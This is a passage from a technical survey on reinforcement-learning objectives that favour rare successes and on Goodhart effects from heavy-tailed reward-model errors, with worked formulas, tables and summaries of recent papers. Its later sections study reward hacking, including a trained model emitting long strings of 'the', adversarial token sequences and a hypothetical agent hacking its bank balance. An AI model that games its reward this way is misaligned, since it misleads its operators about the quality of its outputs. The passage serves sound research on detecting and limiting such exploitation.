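The pattern did not hold for jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, where the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no large group of requests with success rates near zero. A power law must eventually end on any finite benchmark. Either the hardest problem determines the failure rate, which then falls exponentially, or the model cannot solve some problems and the failure rate levels off.

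The explanation also improves forecasts. In tests on synthetic data, estimating b by fitting the distribution of success rates produced about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the overall failure curve.

These results support a limited version of the claim about rare successes. Most of the benefit of extra attempts comes from problems the model seldom solves. Problem difficulty is heavy-tailed, but the rewards are not, because every solved problem counts equally.

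### Training for the best of k attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. *Max@k* extends this to graded rewards and is the expected highest reward among k attempts.

*Deep symbolic regression* (2019) introduced an early version of this kind of training, called a risk-seeking policy gradient. The task was to find a formula that fits a dataset, where only the best formula matters. The method trains on the highest-scoring share of attempts, whereas CVaR training uses the lowest-scoring share. It aims to improve the best results, even if the average and worst results suffer.

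Pass@k training has a similar effect across problems. The slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this is about 7.5 for a problem with a 1% success rate and 0.06 for one with a 50% success rate. A small increase in p therefore raises the objective about 120 times as much on the harder problem as on the easier one. In ordinary training, where k = 1, the two increases count equally.

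Ordinary training can make repeated attempts less useful. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. On the CodeContests benchmark, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The model's programs had become less varied, and some already rare solutions had become almost unobtainable.

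To train for max@k instead, their method samples n attempts and considers every subset of size k. An attempt's credit is the sum of the best rewards in the subsets that contain it, divided by the total number of subsets. With four attempts and k = 2, there are six pairs. If one attempt succeeds, it gets a credit of 3/6 and each failure gets 1/6. If two succeed, they get 3/6 each and the failures get 2/6 each. If three succeed, every pair contains a success, so all four attempts get 3/6 and these attempts don't change the model.

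Bagirov and colleagues added an approximate correction to this existing estimate for attempts from a slightly earlier version of the model, so that training could use each batch several times. They sampled eight programs per problem and rewarded each by the share of tests it passed.

| Benchmark | max@1 before | max@1 after | max@128 before | max@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.317 | 0.370 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
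| LiveCodeBench | 0.266 | 0.338 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
| LiveBench | 0.158 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.226 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.619 | 0.710 |

Both measures improved on all five benchmarks. On four of them, the method also had a higher max@128 than four other ways of training for the best attempt. On CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, all four alternatives ended with a lower max@128 than the original model. However, the method did worse than the alternatives on single attempts on CodeContests, where they reached max@1 scores of 0.375 to 0.394.

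### The effect on single attempts

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived the best possible policy for pass@k training with a KL penalty. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, p₀ the success rate on a prompt before training and p* the rate afterwards. Then

p*/(1 − p*) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)/λ).

At k = 1, training multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by the same factor, e^(1/λ). At higher k, the factor is smaller for prompts that the model already answers well. The table gives the solutions for three prompts with λ = 0.5.

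| Success rate before training | After pass@1 training | After pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| 80% | 97% | 81% |
| Average of the three | 64% | 56% |

Pass@1 training is better if the model has one attempt at each prompt. With four attempts, the average chance of at least one success is 75% after pass@1 training and 88% after pass@4 training. The choice of objective therefore depends on how many attempts the model will have and whether users can recognise a success.

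The formula also leads to a training method that needs only one new response per prompt for each update, whereas earlier pass@k methods needed at least k. Before training, engineers estimate p₀ for each prompt from a set of sample responses and solve for p*. They then multiply the reward for a correct response by k(1 − p*)^(k−1) and use an ordinary training method.

For graded rewards, the multiplier varies with the reward. A small increase at reward level r is weighted in proportion to kF(r)^(k−1), where F(r) is the chance that another attempt scores no more than r. The increase therefore matters most when the other k − 1 attempts are unlikely to score higher. In experiments with graded rewards, Matrenok and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the share of the original model's responses that scored no higher.

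They trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B on the MATH collection of competition problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition held after both models' release. Compared with pass@1 training, training with k of 2 or 4 usually improved single-attempt results less, but consistently did better when the models had many attempts. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern on hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On held-out MATH problems, the less compute-intensive method performed about as well as a specialised pass@k method.

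The formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a pass@k update can therefore lower the success rate of single attempts. This happens when the changes that help on hard prompts conflict with those that help on easy ones.

Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% but lowers it on an easy prompt from 90% to 85%. The average success rate of single attempts falls by two percentage points. But pass@5 rises from 4.9% to 9.6% on the hard prompt and falls by less than 0.01 percentage points on the easy one. Training on pass@5 would therefore favour the update, which is harmful if most users see only the first answer.

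### Estimating the best of many from a few

A company might generate hundreds of responses to an important question but be unable to afford that many for every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, propose a way to train for the best of N responses while generating only m, where m is much smaller than N. Like the extreme-value methods for CVaR, their method extrapolates from the moderately extreme values in a sample.

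The method assumes that the upper tail of the rewards for each prompt has the shape of a normal distribution. With m = 64 responses per prompt, it takes the 16 highest rewards and computes their mean and standard deviation. It then estimates the best of N as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple depends on N and is about 2.7 for N = 128. Training increases the probability of responses in the top quarter, with more weight on those further above the cutoff.

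Under this assumption, the bias in the estimated gradient is at most of order √(log N)/m and its variance is at most of order log(N)/m. Both bounds grow slowly with N, so a small sample can replace a large one. A second version of the method reduces the bias further.

The formula assumes that rewards have an approximately normal tail, and it can be far off when they do not. If rewards followed a Pareto distribution with a = 3 and a minimum of 1, the formula would put the average highest reward among 10,000 attempts at 9.6, when the true value is 29. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that tails are approximately normal for several combinations of language model and reward model, and they note that other tail shapes could replace the normal one.

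The main experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions and tested it on 250 new prompts. The table compares the new method with three others. A separate language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, also compared each alternative's selected responses with the new method's, without being told which was which.

| Method | Average reward of one response | Average best of 128 | Judge's preference for the new method |
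|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 12.15 | 60.8% |
| Best earlier method aimed at best-of-N | −1.45 | 12.51 | 58.0% |
| Normalised GRPO | 0.45 | 13.12 | 54.4% |
| New method | 0.58 | 13.72 | – |

The new method had the highest reward both for a single response and for the best of 128. But normalised GRPO, which is not designed for best-of-N, improved on GRPO by about 60% as much. The judge preferred the new method to normalised GRPO on 136 of 250 prompts, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

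Reward gains also did not reliably lead the judge to prefer the new method. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its gain over GRPO for the best of 128 was 3.5, more than twice as large, but the judge preferred it on only 57.6% of prompts.

Even when the model had 512 attempts in the test, training with N set to 128 gave a larger gain over GRPO (1.52) than training with N set to 512 (0.46). Li and colleagues suggest that a larger N puts too much weight on noisy estimates of the tail. In practice, N therefore controls how strongly training emphasises the highest rewards and does not have to match the number of attempts the model gets in use.

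### Training a model on one problem

The methods discussed so far train a model on many prompts so that it will do well on new ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on a single scientific or engineering problem and keep only the best solution it finds, so its average performance doesn't matter.

Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps an archive of solutions and repeats these steps 50 times:

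1. Choose eight starting points from the archive. The selection rule favours solutions whose best descendants scored highly, with a bonus for those it has rarely used.
2. Have the model make 64 attempts to improve on each starting point, 512 in total.
3. Run each attempt and compute its reward, such as the inverse of a program's running time.
4. Update the model using the entropic objective, so that each attempt's weight within its group is proportional to exp(β × reward).
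5. Add the best new solutions to the archive.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one value of β for every problem. A large β can make training unstable early on, when a few attempts are far better than the rest, but a small β has almost no effect later, when improvements are tiny. They therefore set β separately for each group of 64 attempts, so that the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is log 2. Giving equal weight to half the attempts and none to the others would produce the same divergence.

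This limits the influence of an outlier. If 63 attempts have the same reward and one does better, the better attempt gets about 31% of the total weight, however large its lead. With a lead of 1, β is about 3.4, and with a lead of 10 it is about 0.34. A fixed β of 3.4 would give almost all the weight to an attempt with a lead of 10.

They ran the method on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, for about $500 per problem. The table compares the method's results with the best earlier result by a person or an AI system, and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. In the two autocorrelation problems and Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the goal is to find tighter bounds on mathematical constants. TriMul and MLA are competitions to write fast programs for graphics chips.

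| Task | Better direction | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
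| MLA, first test machine (microseconds) | lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest | higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set new records on seven of these nine tasks, some by small margins. It did not beat the earlier results on the second autocorrelation inequality or MLA, and it only matched the record on a tenth task, packing circles into a square. On the cell data, an evolutionary search with the same model and number of attempts scored 0.70, so training added little there.

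On TriMul, 25,600 independent attempts produced programs several times slower than those TTT-Discover produced with the same number of attempts. Learning from earlier attempts and building on them was therefore much more effective than drawing many samples and hoping for an outlier.

Further tests on the H100 version of TriMul separated the contributions of the training objective and the archive.

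| Training | Archive | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic objective, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| None | yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| None | no | 5,352 |

The archive made the largest difference. Training with the entropic objective but no archive was hardly better than no training. When the archive was included, switching from the average reward to the entropic objective cut the running time by a further 39%. Rare successes mattered mainly because later attempts could start from them. These figures are for one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

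Training on a single problem can also narrow the search too quickly. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, ran a smaller version of TTT-Discover on four mathematical tasks and classified the solutions by type of algorithm. By the fifth round of training, the solutions were only as varied as a set with about 1.6 equally common types.

They then trained five variants of the model together and gave a bonus to attempts on which the variants' predictions disagreed. This kept the variety at about 2.7 types and improved the best result on three of the four tasks. Training with an objective that favours the highest rewards can therefore still underexplore unfamiliar approaches that might eventually do better.

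### Finding and recognising a success

As with unseen disasters, changing the weights cannot help with a success that never occurs in training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. Large weights on rare successes then make training noisy, because the few groups that contain one produce large updates.

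Partial credit can help training. When Bagirov and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO and rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 21.1% to 9.2% and pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised pass@1, as described above. TTT-Discover also depends on graded rewards, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with binary rewards to future work.

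Choosing the best attempt also requires a reliable way to check attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct and passes the check, while one in 1,000 is wrong but also passes. About 10 out of 11 accepted answers will then be wrong. Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer will pass, but does not change this proportion.

The mathematical results from TTT-Discover avoid this problem because anyone can calculate the bound a proposed construction gives. The practical results are less certain. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning programs met the rules, but warned that their use of low-precision numbers might cause instability in real workloads. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the cell-data result, cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights. The risk of a misleading score is greater when the score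 comes from a learned reward model, because selecting the highest score also selects for errors in the reward.

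## What happens when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

An output's proxy reward U is the sum of its true utility V and an error X:

U = V + X.

An output can therefore get a very high score because it is very good, because the score is badly wrong, or because of a mix of the two. *Goodhart's law* is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How far the law applies to U depends on the tails of V and X, and on whether large errors tend to occur with good outputs or bad ones.

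### Selecting for a high score

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, treat optimisation as selection. Assuming that V and X are independent, they keep only the outputs with U of at least t and examine how the average V changes as t rises.

If an output's true value V and the error X in its score are both normal with mean zero and the same variance, half of any score comes from V on average. Outputs that score 10 have an average V of 5, and outputs that score 20 have an average V of 10. Higher-scoring outputs are therefore still better on average, although V rises only half as much as the score.

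The result is very different if V is standard normal and the error X follows a Pareto distribution with a = 3 and a minimum of 1. An error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a V above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10^23. Almost every output that scores far above 10 does so because of its error, and its V is much like that of any other output.

Selection still slightly favours good outputs, because an output with utility v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Its chance of passing is (t/(t − v))^a times that of an output with zero utility, or about 1 + av/t times. The average V of the selected outputs is therefore about a·Var(V)/t, which is 0.3 at t = 10, 0.03 at t = 100 and 0.003 at t = 1,000. In this selection version of catastrophic Goodhart, U rises without limit as selection gets stricter, while the average V returns to its starting level of zero.

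*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the essay, proves the result whenever X is subexponential and V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, whose boundaries move outwards as t rises:

1. Very negative values of V are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
2. For moderate values of V, the chance of passing is almost the same throughout the range, so selection hardly changes their distribution.
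3. Outputs for which V and X are both large are too rare to matter, by the principle of a single big jump.
4. Outputs for which V alone nearly reaches t are too rare because V has the lighter tail.

"Sufficiently lighter" means that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero for some p above 1. If V and X both follow power laws, V's tail exponent must exceed X's by more than 1. With exponents of 2.5 for V and 2 for X, nearly all of the highest scores come from errors, but V is so large in the few remaining cases that its average still grows without limit.

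The appendix also proves a result in the other direction. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, as it does for a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected outputs grows without limit. An exponential error is light-tailed, but its ratio does not approach zero. If X is exponential with a mean of 1 and V is standard normal, the average V levels off at 1.

These results describe the limit, but moderate selection often helps even when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated best-of-N selection with N up to 65,536. In most cases V had a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, V rose throughout. In five of six combinations with heavy-tailed log-normal or Student-t errors, V rose at first and began to fall when N was around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it began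 to fall much later. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail exponent is 0.5, V never rose noticeably above zero.

With those standard deviations, U and V have a correlation of about 0.89 across all outputs, so a high overall correlation gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough rule for a true utility spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error. If the correlation is ρ, selecting less than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs may lower the average utility. At ρ = 0.99 that share is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

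### A large reward for little KL divergence

RLHF usually uses a KL penalty instead of a threshold, and the main theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers this case. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy for any desired gain c:

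1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of each by the same factor.
3. Reduce the probabilities of all other outputs by a common factor, so that the total is still 1.

The average reward rises by at least about c, because outputs with rewards above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence is at most about

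(c/t) · log(c/(t · P(U > t))).

This expression approaches zero as t rises if the tail is heavy, because −log P(U > t) then grows more slowly than t. It does not approach zero for an exponential tail, where −log P(U > t) grows in proportion to t.

The table applies the construction to a Pareto reward with a = 2 and a minimum of 1, setting c to 10. KL divergence is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

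| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

The rise is 20 instead of 10 because rewards above t average 2t when a = 2. In the middle row, the rise is 0.001 × 20,000 = 20.

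With light tails, a similar gain requires a much larger KL divergence from the original distribution. If the reward is exponential with a mean of 1, changing to an exponential distribution with a mean of 11 raises the mean by 10 with the smallest possible divergence, which is 10 − log 11, or about 7.6 nats. A gain of 20 requires about 17 nats. For a standard normal reward, gains of 10 and 20 require 50 and 200 nats.

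True utility hardly changes under these policies if V is light-tailed. When V is standard normal, a policy with a KL divergence of d can change the average of V by at most √(2d). This limit is about 0.15 in the middle row of the table and 0.02 in the last. This holds whether or not V and X are independent.

Applying the theorem to a language model takes one more step, because the model generates text one token at a time and doesn't set the distribution of rewards directly. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original text distributions equals the one between the corresponding reward distributions. The new probabilities of complete texts then determine the probability of each next token.

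### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A training algorithm learns from the outputs it samples. In the middle row of the table, the reference policy produces a reward above 10,000 only once in 100 million outputs, so a training run with a million sampled outputs would have about a 1% chance of containing one. Training is more likely to reach extreme rewards if it can move gradually through outputs with steadily increasing errors.

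Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that average reward and KL divergence would both grow during training with an ordinary penalty, in which case V might grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep it near a target. Under a cap, the more divergence goes towards increasing reward errors, the less is left for improving quality. If V is standard normal, half a nat of divergence can raise its average by 1. In the Pareto example, using the same half nat to make outputs with rewards above 10,000 more likely would raise the average reward by about 700.

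For their demonstration, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a KL target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error, which depended on how often the word "the" appeared, to form the proxy reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote long strings of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. This shows that training can find an extreme error when longer repetitions lead towards it step by step. It is not evidence that ordinary reward models contain such errors, and capping the reward would have prevented the result.

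*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 forum post about the theorem, warns that a policy of this kind matches the reference policy nearly all the time, so the problem could be difficult to notice from its outputs. A commenter replied that a rare reward large enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as an outlier during training. The author agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post. The reply is convincing when engineers can see every reward used in training, but it does not cover a model that works out how to get an extreme reward without having received one before, which the commenter considered possible but speculative.

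### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

The rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on generated text. Starling's rewards on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one estimate suggested a tail exponent of about 5, but they were also consistent with a light tail. Generated text is the more relevant case because RLHF starts from a language model.

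Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also used optimisation to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's outputs. Llama gave this sequence a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead draw every output from the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's outputs.

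These 2024 tests are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in two fairly small reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because V and X could in principle both have heavy tails that cancel in the sum. A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards always have a maximum, and the practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

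Newer evidence suggests that optimisation can change the reward distribution. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that open reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model under a KL penalty. They passed token sequences directly to the reward model, so the outputs did not have to be meaningful text. The reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

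The experiment shows reward exploitation in a larger model than those tested in 2024, but it does not show that the theorem's condition holds. A distribution can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution and still be light-tailed. The theorem also concerns rewards under the reference policy, whereas the observed tail appeared under a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made the rewards more extreme by raising the size of each one to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the order of the outputs. Training with a KL penalty then raised the proxy reward, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and later collapsed. The two scores diverged less clearly with the original rewards. These results fit the theory, although the stronger reward model was only a substitute for human judgement.

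Estimates of a tail's shape can also be misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the shape parameter ξ (1/a for a power law) for toxicity scores of text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The scores, which lie between 0 and 1, also appeared heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, where ξ was close to zero or slightly negative.

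The rewards in the 2024 tests had no fixed limit, so the tests avoid the problem with limited scales, but they are still subject to sampling error. In the formula that Zhou uses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n when n values exceed the threshold. The top 1% of 16,000 outputs contains 160 values, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 for a light tail. Such a test could easily miss a power law with an exponent of 8 or 10. Even a ξ of zero would not rule out a heavy tail, because ξ is also zero for a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed enough for the KL theorem to apply.

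Future rewards may have heavier-tailed errors, particularly if they depend on events in the world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth. The agent might pursue a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show an astronomical balance, even though this would not benefit its operators to a comparable degree. It also notes that reinforcement learning agents have exploited faults in physics simulations to obtain values thousands of times larger than normal. These examples are reasons to expect heavy-tailed errors in some systems, but nobody has measured how common such errors are.

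### When errors depend on utility

The theorem about low-KL policies does not assume independence, but the reassuring results about light-tailed errors do. The policy that maximises average U minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

If V and X are independent, the factor e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so utility improves as much as it would if the reward contained no error. If V is standard normal, its average is 1/β, which grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

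Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds only if the errors have a tail lighter than every exponential. If X is exponential with a mean of 1, E[e^(X/β)] is infinite when β is 1 or less, and no optimal policy exists.

Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that independence between V and X is a strong assumption. They expect the value V to vary more for more complicated plans, and the error X to vary more too because such plans are harder to evaluate. However, some excellent outputs may have smaller errors than usual, such as formal proofs, which people can check efficiently.

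A reviewer of the essay found independence implausible for a more basic reason. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and optimisation may lead to situations where it does not. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling models of people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one designed to manipulate the expert. In such cases, the largest errors occur in particular kinds of output, which may be bad.

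Experiments also suggest that error and utility are dependent. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true performance, as judged by a larger reward model. Independent errors with sufficiently light tails would not cause this. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, so they think dependence is the likely explanation, though they do not rule out heavy tails that their search missed.

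If errors are independent of utility V, selecting for a high score never makes average utility worse than choosing at random, because a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold. Selection can do much worse than that when errors depend on V, even if the proxy is unbiased. Suppose 99.9% of outputs have a standard normal V and no error. The other 0.1% have a V of −100 and an error that is equally likely to be 200 or −200. The average error is zero for every value of V, and no error is larger than 200, but nearly every output that scores above 10 has a V of −100.

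*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a milder example, in which V is standard normal and the error X is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1. The average V of the selected outputs approaches 1, not zero as the paper says, because outputs with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The paper is still right that selection stops improving V even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

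*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a similar effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores are normal in both groups, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Best-of-N selection may improve accuracy at first, but the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring right one. This happens at roughly

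N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover is at about 3,000 attempts. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers the crossover to about seven attempts.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies the possible outcomes without assuming independence. It considers outputs that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises.

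| Outcome | Correlation between U and V among the selected outputs | Average V of the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | approaches zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | approaches its minimum |

The maximum and minimum may be infinite. Catastrophic Goodhart is a weak case under this definition because V returns to its starting level without falling to its minimum.

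If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average V above a high threshold m is about

m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

If V has a larger variance than X, the numerator is always positive, so V grows without limit whatever the covariance. In this case, called benign Goodhart, the correlation between score and V among the selected outputs still approaches zero, because the scores concentrate just above the threshold and their remaining differences carry little information about V.

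The assumption about the variances is essential. If V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m. Stricter selection then makes V worse without limit, even though both variables are normally distributed. Light-tailed errors that depend on utility are therefore harmless only if they are small enough or not strongly correlated with low utility.

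Their heavy-tailed example has a true utility V that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so its minimum is zero. With the smallest possible error set to 1, the chance of an error above x, given V, is

P(X > x | V) = exp(−V(x^a − 1)).

Large errors are therefore much more likely when V is close to zero. Averaging over V gives P(X > x) = x^(−a), a power law with tail exponent a. (The article's shape parameter is a + 1 because it comes from the density.) For a large threshold m, the average V of the selected outputs is about m^(−a). This is strong Goodhart, since the average approaches V's minimum of zero as m grows. If the same power-law errors were independent of V, the average V would return to 1.

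In this example, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the average V is about 0.0001 when a = 2 and 0.000001 when a = 3. An error that large occurs only when V is around 1/100^a, so the output is worse when a is larger. This pattern depends on the particular relationship between V and X used here, so it does not mean that lighter tails are generally more dangerous.

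Earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang uses some of the same terms differently. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among the highest scores is near zero, and strong when it is negative. Under their definition, independent errors can cause strong Goodhart, because stricter selection can lower V from a previous peak, though never below its starting level. They also construct a case with dependent errors in which V falls without limit, even though the error has the same variance and a mean of zero for every value of V, and only the thickness of its tail changes.

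*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because favourable outcomes require narrow conditions and nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. The theorems support the concern that harm is possible, but not the claim that it is the default, because they assume particular relationships between V and X and do not show how often those relationships occur in real systems.

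In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the post's author expected errors to have heavier tails than utility, in which case the result would depend mostly on how good the outputs with extremely large errors are. A commenter concluded that the theory can justify virtually any outcome if error and utility are not independent. Measuring only the reward's tail cannot show how good the outputs with extremely large errors are.

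*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring how scores relate to true utility by comparing the rank of each output's score with its true utility in a fixed set of candidates. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect the result. This suits best-of-N, because such rescaling does not change which output wins. The method needs candidates whose true utility is already known, so it is easiest to use for problems with checkable answers.

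## Limiting heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail with heavy-tailed rewards because making a very rare output much more common adds little to the KL divergence. Engineers can use a penalty that grows faster as rare outputs become more common, limit the reward, or combine several reward models.

### Penalties on large probability ratios

Let L(y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of output y. For α above 1, the *Rényi divergence* of order α is

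D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log E₀[L^α],

where E₀ is the average over outputs from the reference policy. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, the quantity that CVaR's worst-case distributions limit. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² = E₀[L²] − 1 is the *chi-squared divergence*.

The average proxy reward under the new policy is E₀[L·U]. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product in terms of the moments of its two factors:

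E₀[L·U] ≤ (E₀[L^α])^(1/α) · (E₀|U|^p)^(1/p), where p = α/(α − 1).

The first factor on the right equals exp((α − 1)D_α/α). A limit on the Rényi divergence therefore limits the average proxy reward whenever the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) under the reference policy. At α = 2 the condition is finite variance, and the average reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations.

For a power law with tail exponent a, the order α must be above a/(a − 1), which is 3 when a = 1.5 and 6 when a = 1.2. No order is high enough if the mean is infinite.

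The policies from the KL theorem illustrate the condition. Each raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to 10/t, which increases the average reward by almost the same amount at every threshold.

| Threshold t | KL divergence, a = 2 | χ², a = 1.5 | χ², a = 2 | χ², a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.8 | 100 | 10,000 |
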